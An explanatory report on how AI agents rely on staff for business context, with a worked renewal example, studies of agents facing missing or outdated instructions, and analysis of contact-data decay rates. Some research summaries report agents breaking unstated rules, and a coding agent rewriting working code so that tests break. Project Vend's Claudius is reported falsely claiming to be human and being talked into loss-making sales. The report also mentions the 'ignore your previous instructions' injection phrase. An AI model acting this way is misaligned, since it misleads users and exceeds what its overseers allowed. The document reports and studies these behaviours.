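# How AI agents depend on staff for context, and why that often fails

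## What do AI agents need people to tell them?

An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to carry out a task over many steps without a person directing each one. Google DeepMind, describing its research agent Co-Scientist, says a chatbot answers a query, while an agent takes a goal, plans how to reach it, works through the steps (sometimes several at once) and corrects errors as it goes. Its tools let it affect things outside the conversation. For example, a research agent can query scientific databases, and an agent in a sales department can read customer records, draw up a quote and email it. Companies also use agents for customer support, operations and writing software.

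To do any of this well, an agent needs context, meaning the facts about a particular case or organisation that it cannot know from its training. Developers train an agent's language model on a very large body of text collected up to some date. The model learns from that text how contracts work and what a polite renewal letter looks like, but not that the purchasing manager at a particular flooring wholesaler left in November and that the finance director has signed the orders since. Nobody published that information, which is probably newer than the training data and may be out of date in a year.

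A more capable model helps only a little with this. It might notice that recent emails from the wholesaler carry a different signature and draw the right conclusion, but only if someone sent those emails and the agent has access to them. The usual remedy is retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches the company's own documents for relevant passages and adds them to the model's input. This gives the model private and recent facts, along with whatever is wrong with the documents. IBM warns companies that want to build agents that the answer can still be wrong if the search returns an outdated policy.

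Companies keep much of their context in databases. A system of record is the database an organisation treats as the authoritative source for a fact. If the payroll system and a manager's spreadsheet disagree about a salary, for example, the organisation uses the payroll figure. For facts about customers, the system of record is usually the customer relationship management (CRM) software, where staff record customers, contacts and deals. Its entries can still be false. An experienced salesperson often knows which ones are, but an agent lacks that knowledge unless someone passes it on.

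Records are one context channel, a route by which what people know reaches an agent. The others are briefings, exception reports and answers to the agent's requests. Staff have to do some work for each of them.

### What staff have to do

People's most basic job is to keep records current. When someone learns that a customer has a new buyer or has dropped a product, they have to update the CRM. Sometimes the fact is never recorded, because the salesperson hears it on a call and goes straight into the next one. Sometimes an entry was right when someone made it, but the customer has changed since. An entry can also be wrong from the start, for example because a colleague picked the wrong company from a list. And an agent can miss a recorded fact if it is in a free-text note or an old email thread that the agent does not search.

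In IBM's 2026 research, 65% of employees said the guidelines governing their work were already outdated. IBM also cites a 2023 survey by Gartner, a research firm, in which 47% of digital workers said they struggled to find the information they needed. These surveys suggest the problem is common but don't reliably show how common, because both asked people for their impressions, neither figure is about CRM entries, and IBM sells software for the problem. IBM says office workers cope by asking the colleague who knows where everything is. That works until the colleague is away or leaves, and an agent that only reads documents cannot ask a colleague.

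In March 2026, after several outages on its shopping site, Amazon said that one of them involved an engineer who followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon has a stake in that account, and the wider role of AI in the incidents is disputed. Fortune (2026), drawing on the Financial Times, reported that an internal document had first listed AI-assisted changes as a factor in a pattern of incidents, but that the reference was gone by the time of the meeting the document was written for. Amazon replied that none of the incidents involved AI-written code. The wiki account is easier to believe because Amazon was describing a fault in its own record-keeping.

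Staff also have to brief the agent. They do this when they set it up, with written instructions about prices, tone and limits, and again at each handoff, when they pass it the information and responsibility for a case they have been handling themselves. A briefing can leave out something that everyone in the office takes for granted. It can contain a mistake, such as a discount limit of 15% where the manager meant 10%. It can also go out of date, for example if the pricing policy changes in April but the January instructions stay in place. If several versions of the instructions exist in different folders, the agent may retrieve the wrong one.

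Agents also need to be told about exceptions, which are facts that make the usual rule or record wrong for a particular case. An agent may quote a customer using the correct current price from the CRM and the standard increase required by policy, but the quote is still wrong if someone promised the customer last autumn that the price would not go up. To report that promise, a person has to realise that it matters to an agent whose work they may never see. Often nobody reports it. When someone does, the report may come after the agent has acted, be attached to the wrong account, or go to a colleague in a chat message the agent can't access.

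Finally, staff have to answer alerts and approval prompts. An alert is a message from a system asking a person to notice or do something. An approval prompt is an agent's request that a person allow a specific action before the agent takes it. In these cases the agent has already spotted that it needs a human, but that person can miss the message, read it late, or answer it wrongly. People approve most of the prompts they receive, and a manager who clicks "approve" without opening the customer's record has given the agent permission but no information. If a good answer stays in the message thread and never reaches the CRM, the same question will come up again next year.

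### One renewal, step by step

An ordinary company, invented for this example, sells one-year software subscriptions to 1,000 business customers. Ten account managers look after 100 customers each, and a sales manager sets the pricing rules. An agent handles the renewals, working from the CRM. It starts about 20 renewals a week, each 90 days before the contract ends. Under its briefing, it raises prices by 4% and can give discounts of up to 10% without asking.

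One of the customers is the flooring wholesaler. Its contract ends on 30 June.

1. Find the contract. On 1 April the agent searches the CRM for contracts that end in 90 days. It relies on the salesperson who typed the end date when the deal closed. If that person typed 30 July, the agent will start a month late and nothing on the screen will look odd.
2. Choose whom to write to. The CRM still lists the purchasing manager who left in November. The agent relies on the account manager, who heard about the departure on a call in December and meant to update the entry.
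3. Decide how many licences to quote for. The wholesaler pays for 40, and 28 people log in. The agent gets both numbers from the billing system and the product's usage logs, so it relies on nobody to tell it.
4. Set the price. The agent applies the 4% increase from its briefing. It relies on the sales manager to revise the briefing whenever the policy changes.
5. Check for exceptions. After a week of outages last autumn, the account manager promised the finance director over the phone that the price would stay the same for the next contract. The agent relies on the account manager to report this. The CRM contains no trace of it.
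6. Send the quote and wait. Ten days pass without a reply. The agent sends the account manager an alert, asking whether the contact is still right, and relies on the account manager to read it and answer.
7. Negotiate. The account manager answers, and the quote goes to the finance director, who objects to the increase and wants 15% off. That is over the agent's limit, so it sends the sales manager an approval prompt. It relies on the sales manager to look into the case. The prompt shows the customer, the discount and the amount of money. It does not mention the promise, because nobody reported it.
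8. Record the result. The agent writes the new price and end date into the CRM. If the account manager and the finance director settle the last details by phone, the agent relies on the account manager to enter them. Next year's renewal will start from whatever is there.

Only the licence count needs no help from staff, because a machine already logs it. Staff don't have to report any fact that is logged automatically. An agent might also find the promise about the price by reading call transcripts, but only if the company recorded the call. It would still depend on somebody's memory for a promise made over lunch.

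Small error rates add up over a process like this. Suppose the agent has the right end date for 95% of customers, has the right contact for 95%, and has been told about any exception that applies for 95%. If these are independent, all three are right for about 86% of customers (0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95), and about 143 renewals out of 1,000 have at least one fault. The 95% is made up, and the independence is doubtful, since an account manager who neglects one field probably neglects others. The faults would then fall in fewer renewals, with more in each.

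The pricing rule, by contrast, needs only one briefing for all 1,000 customers, so a mistake in that briefing affects every renewal until someone corrects it. IBM similarly says that a wrong policy is a knowledge problem when one agent uses it, but becomes an operating problem when several agents act on it.

The alert about the silent contact can also be a false alarm, which is an alert sent when no problem is present. A customer may not reply because its purchasing manager has left, because the manager is on holiday, or because the company is quietly looking for another supplier, and the agent can't tell which from the silence. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 customers have a wrong contact in the CRM. The base rate, meaning the share of all cases in which the problem is present, is then 5%. If none of those 50 reply, and a fifth of the other 950 are just slow to reply, the agent sends 50 alerts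 that are worth reading and 190 false alarms, and the account managers can't tell them apart without checking.

### How much agents still relied on people in late 2026

AI agents still need people even in software development, where much of the context is already in text they can read, such as code and bug reports, and automatic tests catch many mistakes. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), on one of the company's most advanced models, found that automation had reached some components of AI research and development but "humans remain involved". The news site Decrypt reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (October 2026) that, according to Google DeepMind, about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, even though AI wrote most of the lab's production code.

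Other statements from that autumn put more emphasis on what AI does by itself. In September, Anthropic said that its Claude models "lead" 26% of its AI research and development work (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). In late November, DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps to build its successors, a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities. Both statements are compatible with the 88%. Claude does not lead roughly three quarters of Anthropic's work in this area, and The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) describes DeepMind's approach as AI systems assisting scientists, so scientists are still involved.

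Steering a code change, as counted in the 88%, might mean giving the agent a fact it lacked, but it might also mean choosing what to build or sending back work that was not good enough. The figure also measures only how often people took part, not how well they did it. Still, sales and support seem unlikely to need people less than coding does, because so much of the context there is in phone calls and in people's heads.

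Companies that sell agents assume this dependence in their advice to customers. IBM recommends starting with a question that has an approved source and "a clear owner who can keep that source current". Microsoft tells customers who build agents on SharePoint, its document-sharing system, to confirm that each site has an assigned owner. For its customer service software, Microsoft says that preparing knowledge for the AI assistant "is not a finite process", because someone has to keep the assistant's copy up to date with the original. In slides for the public sector, Microsoft says each agent should also have a named accountable owner, and a written agreement with co-owners about who takes over when team members leave.

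This advice is sensible, but it suits some kinds of context better than others. A pricing policy is a document, so a company can name an owner for it. Ownership is harder to assign for the contact details of 1,000 customers. The account manager for the flooring wholesaler in effect owns 100 customer records, any of which can become outdated without anyone at the customer thinking to call. The promise to hold the price is harder still, because there is no source for anyone to own until the account manager writes it down.

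## What does an agent do when its information is missing or out of date?

An agent that lacks a fact can look for it, ask someone or guess. Researchers test which it does by taking a task the agent can complete, removing something from the instructions and running the agent again. Agents often guess, and how often they ask varies greatly between models and kinds of work.

In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) removed one or two pieces of information, such as which file to use or what counts as a "top" customer, from tasks in three benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. Each agent tried each task three times and passed if at least one attempt succeeded. The researchers then repeated the runs with a simulated user, a second language model that had the missing facts and answered questions about them. The table gives some of their results for MCP-Atlas, which tests the use of software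 tools, and SWE-Bench Pro, which tests repairs to real code.

| Model and benchmark | Passed with full instructions | Passed with facts missing | Passed with facts missing, able to ask | Runs in which the agent asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, MCP-Atlas | 100% | 47% | 78% | 73% |
| GPT-5.2, MCP-Atlas | 100% | 42% | 74% | 97% |
| GPT-5.2, SWE-Bench Pro | 88% | 69% | 91% | 81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, SWE-Bench Pro | 96% | 79% | 79% | 11% |
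| Gemini 3 Flash, SWE-Bench Pro | 87% | 73% | 72% | 0% |

The fall from 100% to 47% overstates how much an average gap in information lowers performance, because Pu and colleagues kept only tasks that strong models could already do and made sure that half of the MCP-Atlas cases were ones agents had failed in every trial without the missing fact. The gain from asking is more informative. Claude Opus 4.5 recovered 31 of the 53 points it had lost. On code repair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 rarely asked and gained nothing.

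Agents also ask fewer questions when they expect to bother the user. When the instructions described the user as a busy executive, Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked 124 questions over 300 runs. When they described a supervisor waiting to help, it asked 266, and its average score rose further. These results are close to a best case because the simulated user always knew the answer and replied at once, whereas a real employee might be on holiday.

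*AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) was a larger test with newer models. It used seven versions of each of 48 tasks, one complete and six with something ambiguous or missing. It tested five models in four harnesses, the software that gives a model its tools and runs it step by step. Agents succeeded in 76.5% of runs with full information and 19.4% of runs without key details about the sources or systems to use.

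Nobody answered the agents' questions in this experiment, so a run in which the agent sensibly stopped to ask counted as a failure. Huang and colleagues estimate that full answers would have raised the 19.4% figure to 29.1%. Most of the loss would remain because the agents seldom asked. Across the six incomplete versions, they asked in about a tenth of runs in three of the harnesses and in 27% in the fourth. All four harnesses used the same models, so a harness's builder has a lot of influence over whether an agent asks.

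Success fell to zero when the researchers left out the rules about what the agent was allowed to do. Agents still finished 77.5% of these tasks, about as many as with full instructions, but broke an unstated rule every time. The zero is partly a product of the design, since the tasks included tempting tools that the missing rule would have put off limits, and an agent is unlikely to obey a rule it was never given. Still, an agent that doesn't know which file to use may get stuck, which can prompt it to ask, while an agent that is missing a rule can finish the job without getting stuck at all. The promise to hold the wholesaler's price is like a missing rule, because an agent that doesn't know about it can still write and send a quote that looks fine.

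### When the agent has the old fact

Other experiments give the agent a fact that used to be true. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) contains 400 scenarios in which a user says something that makes an earlier statement untrue, without pointing this out. In one, a user gives Seattle as their home, then some time afterwards talks about arranging the utilities at their new flat in Portland. The researchers hid both remarks in a long chat history and then asked about them in three ways.

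In cases like the Portland one, the best model they tested, Gemini 3.1 Pro, gave the right answer 92% of the time when asked outright whether the old fact still held. When asked for ordinary help that depended on the new fact, it got 71% right. When the question took the old fact for granted, it objected only 30% of the time. The scores were lower (69%, 55% and 14%) when the model had to infer one change from another, for example that a user with a broken leg has probably stopped cycling to work.

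The 30% matters most for agents at work, because briefings routinely take facts for granted. A sales manager who writes "send the quote to the purchasing manager" assumes the customer still has a purchasing manager.

*The Memory Trust Gap* (Hu and Ramachandran, 2026) examines what makes a model trust an old note, using four small versions of Qwen3. In one set of tasks, the models had only an outdated note to go on, such as a record of the user's usual airline, and they acted on it in 92% to 100% of cases. This was reasonable, since nothing they were shown contradicted the note. But they almost never picked the right option out of three, while models with no note did so about 35% of the time, by chance.

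In a second set, the model could also see the correct, current value from an authoritative source such as a calendar. All but the smallest model ignored a plain outdated note. The researchers then made the note look more trustworthy, mainly by giving it a later date than the current entry. In the most extreme version, the largest model followed the note every time, and the smallest did so 63% of the time. The larger models were better at reading dates and relied on them more. These models are far smaller than the ones companies use for agents, so the exact pattern may not carry over. But real records can also have misleading dates. If a colleague fixes a typo in the wholesaler's CRM record in March, the "last modified" date changes to March, although nobody has checked whether the purchasing manager still works there.

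### Instruction files for coding agents

Software projects offer the best real-world evidence on briefings. Many contain an instruction file, usually called AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, in which developers explain how to build and test the code, where things are and which conventions to follow. Coding agents load the file at the start of every session, so it serves the same purpose as the sales manager's standing instructions for the renewals agent.

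These files seem to help little. In *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) gave four coding agents 138 tasks from 12 projects. Files written by the projects' developers raised success by 2.4% on average, which could easily be chance, and raised costs by up to 19%. Files written by a model brought no gain and raised costs by 20% to 23%. The agents did follow the files. For example, they used a tool called uv 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and almost never otherwise.

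*Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) tested newer models and also found no measurable effect on success. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, passed 53% of its runs without the file and 56% with it. In the near misses that Khatri examined, the agents had made coding mistakes that no fact in the file would have prevented. With only 17 tasks, the study had about a 40% chance of missing even a 30-point improvement.

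A coding agent can read the code, which already contains most of what the file describes. The file seems to help when it adds something the agent can't easily see. In one of Khatri's three projects, the file included a warning that the full set of tests takes over 20 minutes. With that warning, Claude Code ran the full set less often and finished almost a quarter faster, although this result comes from only five tasks. A sales agent is worse off because it can't read a customer the way a coding agent reads code. So the small effects in these studies are weak evidence that briefings don't matter in sales or support.

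Studies differ on how well developers maintain the files. *Toward an Evidence-Based Template for Agent Instruction Files* (Shanto, Islam and colleagues, 2026) found only one recorded modification for 40.4% of the files analysed. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (Xu and Wu, 2026) cites a study of 441 company projects in which 73.8% of such files never changed after the first save. By contrast, *Agent READMEs* (2025) concludes that developers actively maintain the files.

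A file that nobody edits may still be right, so it is more useful to check its contents. In *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?*, Ghimire and Damian (2026) checked 41,090 statements about where files and folders are against the code of 3,346 projects. They estimate that 2.2% were wrong, compared with 3.5% in the documentation that people read. When developers moved code, they corrected 61% of the statements that became outdated as a result, mostly in the same change.

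Even a low error rate affects many projects. The average project had about 12 of these statements. If each has a 2.2% chance of being wrong, independently of the others, about 24% of projects have at least one error. Xu and Wu cite a similar figure from another study, in which an automatic checker flagged possibly outdated references in 23% of 356 projects.

Some projects also give agents more than one instruction file, and the files can conflict. Shanto and colleagues compared 386 pairs of matching sections from different instruction files in the same project and found that 16.1% of the pairs gave divergent guidance. In Dawarich, a location-tracking app, one file requires agents to check formatting with a program called Prettier, and another requires a program called Biome. According to Anthropic's documentation, cited in *Configuration Smells in AGENTS.md Files* (2026), Claude may pick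 arbitrarily between two contradictory rules.

### What agents do with an outdated instruction

Xu and Wu built 40 small projects, each with an outdated instruction file that specifies one convention while all the existing code uses another. For example, the file specifies printing status messages on the screen, but the code writes them to a log. Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 5.5, and OpenAI's Codex CLI, running GPT-6 Sol, added a feature to each project. The agents followed the outdated file in 90.1% of their choices.

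Claude Code pointed out the conflict between the file and the code in 79 of 80 runs, but mostly followed the file anyway. Codex CLI mentioned the conflict in only 2 of 80 runs. In 20 runs it changed working code to agree with the file, and in 17 of those runs the change broke the project's original tests.

Xu and Wu think the cause is a safety measure. Developers train models to obey instructions over anything they read through a tool, so that a web page containing "ignore your previous instructions" can't take control of an agent. The instruction file reaches the model as an instruction, while the code arrives through a tool, so the model follows the file when the two conflict. When the researchers added one sentence giving existing code precedence over documentation, the share of choices that followed the code rose from 4.2% to 91.4%.

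That sentence works because the code was always right in these projects. In real projects, the file sometimes describes changes that the code doesn't have yet. Ghimire and Damian also checked 184 rules about which parts of a program may use which others, and found that the code already broke 18% of them on the day developers wrote them down. Those rules often describe a design the team wants but has not reached. An agent that follows the code over the file would copy the habits the team is trying to drop. Agents can evidently notice when two sources disagree, but someone still has to tell them which one to follow.

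In *When Instruction Files Go Stale*, Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues (2026) tested agents with outdated lines from the instruction files of three real projects. In one project, the file gave a test command for a folder that had since moved. Agents used the outdated path in 78 of 80 runs and still fixed the bug nearly every time. However, Claude Sonnet 5.5 needed about two more tool calls per run, a third more than with a correct file. In 19 of its 40 runs, its first check of the fix ran no tests, but the computer still reported success because of how the agent had written the command.

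None of the agents in the study's 732 runs corrected the instruction file, so the next session would start with the same fault. They recovered because a wrong folder soon causes a problem the agent can see, but a wrong price or contact in a CRM may cause no visible problem until the customer complains.

### A shop that depended on what people told it

In Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), a Claude model nicknamed Claudius ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office. According to Willison, Claudius was instructed to make a profit by stocking popular products, and it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. It could search the web, keep notes and talk to customers over Slack, while people did the physical work. Claudius couldn't see the shop or its customers, so it relied on staff for much of what it knew about both.

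Claudius lost money. Mischievous employees talked it into selling products, particularly tungsten cubes, at a substantial loss. At one point it also claimed to be a human wearing a blue blazer, which is a different problem, because a model can make up false context without anyone's help. Anthropic said it would not hire Claudius, but credited the agent with finding suppliers of unusual items.

For the second phase, Anthropic used newer models and gave Claudius a CRM and a view of its stock. AllMind's *Project Vend* also lists a second agent, Seymour Cash, acting as chief executive. The shop expanded to New York and London, and Anthropic reports that loss-making weeks largely disappeared. The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence* adds that people could still manipulate the agent and that it ran into legal problems.

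Anthropic changed the models and the tools in the same period, so the results can't show which helped more. But Claudius no longer had to rely on chat messages for stock counts and customer histories, which probably made it harder to fool.

Most account managers don't want to trick an agent, but customers have a reason to misrepresent what they were told about prices. Suppose the wholesaler's finance director replies that the account manager promised no increase this year. In the example that is true, but another customer could send the same message without having been promised anything. With no record in the CRM, the agent can't tell the two apart. Whether its policy is to believe customers or to doubt them, it will be wrong about one of the two.

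### What companies report

In June 2026, the news site VentureBeat surveyed 101 companies with more than 100 employees for its VB Pulse series. It reported in *57% of enterprises have watched AI agents be confidently wrong* that 57% had traced a confident but wrong answer from an agent to missing or inconsistent business context in the previous six months, and 31% had done so more than once. In July, the share that had traced at least one such answer was 68%, again from 101 companies, according to Renascence's *Enterprises with AI context layers report agent failures* (2026).

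The 11-point increase may not reflect a real change. Even if the companies were random samples, the true change could be anywhere from a fall of about 2 points to a rise of about 24. The two six-month periods also overlap by five months, so a real increase of 11 points would be possible only if July was very bad.

Some companies in the July survey had a context layer, which is a shared, managed set of definitions of the company's data that all its agents consult. Surprisingly, they were more than twice as likely to report these failures as companies without one, according to Renascence.

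VentureBeat's *Agent context layers* attributes this to better detection. The wording of the question supports that reading, because it covers only failures that someone traced to bad context. If a company has written down what "active customer" means, its staff can discover that an agent used the wrong definition. Without a written definition, they may just see a strange number and blame the model.

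Such failures may also lead companies to adopt a context layer. VentureBeat noted in June that companies that had already seen them were more likely to be adopting one. Companies that build a context layer probably also run more agents on harder questions, which creates more chances for failure. People who have had trouble with context may also be more eager to answer a survey about it.

The comparison does not seem to separate companies cleanly into those with a context layer and those without. In June, 75% of companies had no layer. If that was still true in July, at least 57% of them must have reported a failure for the total to reach 68%, even if every company with a layer reported one. The rate among companies with a layer therefore couldn't have been twice as high. VentureBeat's second article describes the group as companies building or using a layer, which would explain the discrepancy.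 But a failure at a company that is still building its layer can't show that layers don't work.

Sinch, a communications software company, found a similar pattern in its survey of 2,527 senior decision-makers. The University of Georgia's *Three in four large enterprises have rolled back AI agents* reports that 74% of companies had withdrawn a customer-facing agent, rising to 81% among those with the most mature governance. Better detection could explain the higher rate here too, although the leading reason for withdrawing an agent was exposure of customer data.

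VentureBeat's *Where enterprise AI agent governance hasn't caught up* says that the VB Pulse samples are self-selected and that readers should treat some findings as directional. VentureBeat also runs a conference connected to the research. The surveys are decent evidence that many companies have had this problem at least once. They can't show how often agents are wrong, because a company would answer yes whether its agents gave one bad answer in ten or one in a million.

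### Will better models solve this?

Models have improved quickly, and some evidence supports the hope that the next ones will notice gaps and ask. According to *Supersede* (2026), OpenAI's success rate on its own test of updating outdated context rose from 9.4% in 2024 to 75.1% in 2026. In the experiment by Chao and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 55.2% overall, compared with 22.4% for the smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. None of the experiments above tested the most capable models available at the end of 2026, which may do better.

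However, a model that is better at a task isn't necessarily better at handling gaps in its information. In tests by Huang and colleagues, the two GPT-5.6 models had the highest success of the five models with full information, but came fourth and fifth when something was missing or ambiguous. The order stayed the same when the researchers gave the models estimated credit for the questions they had asked. Claude Sonnet 5.5 spotted the outdated instruction file in nearly every run, but that didn't stop it from following the file.

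Changes to the software around the model can matter as much. Chao and colleagues built a memory system that decides which old facts to retire whenever a new one arrives. With it, GPT-4o-mini, an old and weak model, went from 8.7% to 68.0%, scoring higher than Gemini 3.1 Pro did without it. The same team designed both the test and the system, so the gain may not be as large elsewhere. Still, as models and software improve, agents seem likely to get good at handling gaps and conflicts that are visible in their data, such as an empty contact field or two different end dates for the same contract.

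A record that looks complete but is wrong is a harder problem. Suppose that 100 of the software company's 1,000 customer records contain a fault that would spoil the renewal. The fault is visible in 40 of them, and a perfect model finds and fixes those. The other 60 look just like the 900 records that are fine, so the model can't pick them out, just as stock software can't distinguish a wrong count from a right one. The agent could ask the account managers about all 960, but they would get 16 questions for every fault they found, and the agent would still depend on their answers.

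A better model can reduce the 60 by looking for a second source. It might compare the end date in the CRM with the signed contract and find that someone typed July instead of June. Checking takes time and money, so an agent needs rules for when to do it. It also works only if a second source exists, and there may be none for the account manager's promise about the price.

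## How quickly do customer records go out of date?

An agent with no second source for an entry can still use the entry's age, but only if it knows the decay rate, which is the rate at which stored values become wrong because the world has changed. With both, it can estimate the entry's currency, the probability that a value that was correct when entered is still correct.

Companies often say that 22.5% of business contact records go out of date each year. This seems about right for the share of contacts who can no longer be reached using the details on file. But the figure's origin is obscure, and it doesn't suit every field or every kind of customer.

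### Where the 22.5% comes from

HubSpot, a company that sells marketing and CRM software, claims in its *Database Decay Simulation* that email marketing databases degrade by about 22.5% every year. It attributes this to people changing companies and getting a new address, abandoning old accounts, and opting out of the emails. The figure was in circulation by September 2014, when Doyle (2014) credited it to HubSpot in *The Longer You Delay, the More the Data Decay*.

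So the figure measures how many people a marketer can no longer email, not how many records are wrong. A purchasing manager who unsubscribes from a newsletter still has the same job and phone number, and the CRM entry is still correct.

HubSpot describes no sample, period or method for the 22.5%. Doyle wrote that HubSpot had found the number "by using simulation", but the simulation is a calculator for visitors to the website, who enter their number of contacts and web traffic to see how new leads could make up for the losses. The calculator seems to take the 22.5% as given.

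Airscale, which sells contact data, traces the 22.5% figure through HubSpot to MarketingSherpa, a marketing research firm. The original MarketingSherpa study does not seem to be available online, so it is hard to check how many contacts it covered or what it counted as decay. The description has also broadened over time. HubSpot's *How to Use List Analytics To Stop Database Decay* changed "email marketing databases" to "marketing databases" and the figure to 23%. Cleanlist (2026) calls 22.5% the industry benchmark and applies it to business contact data in general.

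Most of the companies that repeat the figure sell a remedy. Cleanlist and Doyle's company clean data, and HubSpot sells software for attracting new contacts. This gives them a reason to prefer a high number and little reason to look for its source, though it doesn't make the figure wrong. They can also be careless. Airscale gives the example of a company that buys 5,000 contacts a month, and counts 22.5% of the year's 60,000 as invalid when the company first writes to them. That would be right only if every contact was already a year old by then. Airscale also prices 5,000 contacts at $0.04 each as $2,000, but the correct total is $200.

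### What other measurements suggest

The best direct measurement comes from Radius, a company that sold business data and predictions based on it. In 2016 it took CRM data on 10,000 business contacts and had them checked again three months later through web research and phone calls. MarketingProfs reports that 757 had moved to another job or could no longer be reached. GZ Consulting's *Radius* (2016) extends this to a full year by assuming that the same share goes out of date every quarter. About 92.4% of contacts stay current each quarter, so 73% (0.924⁴) stay current for the year and 27% go out of date.

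That is close to 22.5%, and the sample was large enough that chance would change the yearly figure by less than two percentage points. It is less certain that one summer is typical of a whole year, or that everyone who couldn't be reached had gone. Radius also had a commercial interest in the result.

Only 252 of the 10,000 email addresses had stopped working after the three months, a third of the number of contacts lost. GZ Consulting explains that some companies set their mail servers not to send bounce messages, and that most keep a departed employee's address active for a while and forward the mail to an assistant or successor. An agent therefore can't rely on bounces to detect departures. If it emails a quote to the flooring wholesaler's former purchasing manager, the quote may arrive in somebody's inbox without any error.

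ZeroBounce, which checks email addresses for a fee, gets similar results from its customers' lists. MediaPost's *Brush Up Your Email List* gives ZeroBounce's yearly estimates as 23% in 2021, 22% in 2022, 25% in 2023 and 28% in 2024, and describes the problem as getting worse. ZeroBounce's *The Email List Decay Report for 2026* (2026) gives a lower estimate for 2025, at least 23%. The lists come from all sorts of businesses, though, and companies that pay to have a list checked may have worse lists than average.

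Official job statistics provide a check from a source with no commercial interest. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics found that 20.6% of workers had been with their employer for a year or less, according to EconoTimes' *Median U.S. Job Tenure Rebounds to 4.1 Years in January 2026* (2026). If total employment is steady, roughly the same share of the previous year's workers have left their employer, because each newcomer fills a place somebody vacated.

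Many people in a CRM, however, are managers or experienced buyers, who change jobs less often than the typical worker. In the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employee Tenure news release 2024*, 70% of workers aged 16 to 19 had been with their employer for a year or less, compared with 10% of those aged 55 to 64. QualityInfo's *Employee Tenure (Still) Averages Four Years* puts median tenure in management occupations at 5.7 years in 2024, compared with 3.9 years for all workers.

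If managers left at a constant rate, their median tenure of 5.7 years would mean that about 11% leave each year. The same method gives 16% for all workers, but 22% of workers had a tenure of a year or less in 2024. The method's estimate is too low, probably because new hires are more likely to leave than people who have stayed for years. Scaling up the managers' figure by the same proportion gives about 15%.

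Some records also go out of date while the contact stays with the same employer. QualityInfo points out that tenure measures time with an employer, not time in a role, so it misses a purchasing manager who moves to the logistics department. Phone numbers and offices change too. Adding these changes to the 15% could easily bring the total to 20% or more. A range of 15% to 30% a year seems plausible for US business contacts, and 22.5% is in the middle of it.

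The rate also depends on who the customers are. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Job Openings and Labor Turnover* (2026) gives monthly separations, which include quits, layoffs and retirements, as a share of jobs. In January 2026 they were 1.9% in finance and insurance, 2.4% in wholesale trade and 6.1% in hotels and restaurants. A company that sells to restaurants can expect its contacts to change faster than one that sells to banks.

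The monthly rate across all industries averaged 3.3% in 2025, or about 40% a year when multiplied by twelve. ZoomInfo, another seller of contact data, quotes turnover of 30% to 40%. The 40% figure is not the share of people who leave, because the same job can turn over more than once. A restaurant may fill and lose the same job three times in a year while the manager stays.

### The arithmetic of decay

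Companies often give the 22.5% a year as 2.1% a month. If 2.1% of the entries that are still correct become wrong each month, 97.9% are correct after one month and 0.979¹², or 77.5%, after twelve. The yearly loss is less than 12 × 2.1% = 25.2% because each month's 2.1% applies to fewer correct entries.

The natural logarithm of 0.775 is −0.255, so the equivalent continuous decay rate is 0.255 a year. The half-life, the time until half the entries are wrong, is the natural logarithm of 2 (0.693) divided by 0.255, or about 2.7 years. A Forrester analyst says the half-life of business data can easily be two years or less, which would mean that at least 29% of entries go wrong each year.

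The table shows how much the choice of rate matters if nobody corrects the entries.

| Entries lost per year | Correct after 1 year | Correct after 2 years | Correct after 3 years | Half-life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 81% | 73% | 6.6 years |
| 15% | 85% | 72% | 61% | 4.3 years |
| 22.5% | 77.5% | 60% | 47% | 2.7 years |
| 30% | 70% | 49% | 34% | 1.9 years |

Suppose that account managers at the invented software company confirm a customer's contact only when the contract comes up for renewal. Each entry is then a year old when the agent next needs it, and at 22.5% a year about 225 of the 1,000 contacts will be wrong, compared with the 50 (5%) assumed in the earlier example. For only 5% to be wrong at this rate, someone would need to have confirmed every contact within about the last ten weeks.

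### How "22.5%" and "70%" can both be quoted

Some companies quote a much higher figure alongside the 22.5%. Landbase (2026) says that business contact data decays at between 22.5% and 70.3% a year, as if these were the two ends of one range. Cleanlist says "up to 70%" for high-turnover industries such as technology startups, but gives 30% to 40% for the same industries a few lines later.

The two numbers can describe the same database if one is the share of fields that go out of date and the other is the share of records with at least one outdated field. Suppose a record has five fields (company, job title, phone number, email and address) and each has a 22.5% chance of going out of date within a year. If the fields change independently, the chance that all five are still right after a year is 0.775⁵, or 28%. The other 72% of records would then have at least one outdated field.

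But the fields don't change independently. When someone takes a job at another company, their employer, phone number and email change at once, and usually their title and address too. Suppose that 20% of contacts change employers in a year, which makes all five fields wrong, and that each field of the remaining contacts has a 3% chance of changing by itself. About 22.4% of entries in each field are still wrong after a year, but only 31% of records have at least one wrong field, compared with 72% if the fields changed independently.

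The 70% figure can be traced to a survey of business cards. In *B2B Data Decay*, the marketing consultant Coe (2020) describes asking 1,025 people at seminars to take out their business card and mark anything that had changed in the previous twelve months. At least one thing had changed on 70.8% of the cards. Doyle dates the same results to 2001, so the survey is much older than Coe's article.

Coe's figures for separate fields show that several changes tended to affect the same person. Job title or function had changed for 65.8% of people, phone number for 42.9%, address for 41.9%, email for 37.3%, company name for 34.2% and personal name for 3.8%. If these changes were independent, about 95% of the cards would have had at least one, well above the 70.8% that Coe found.

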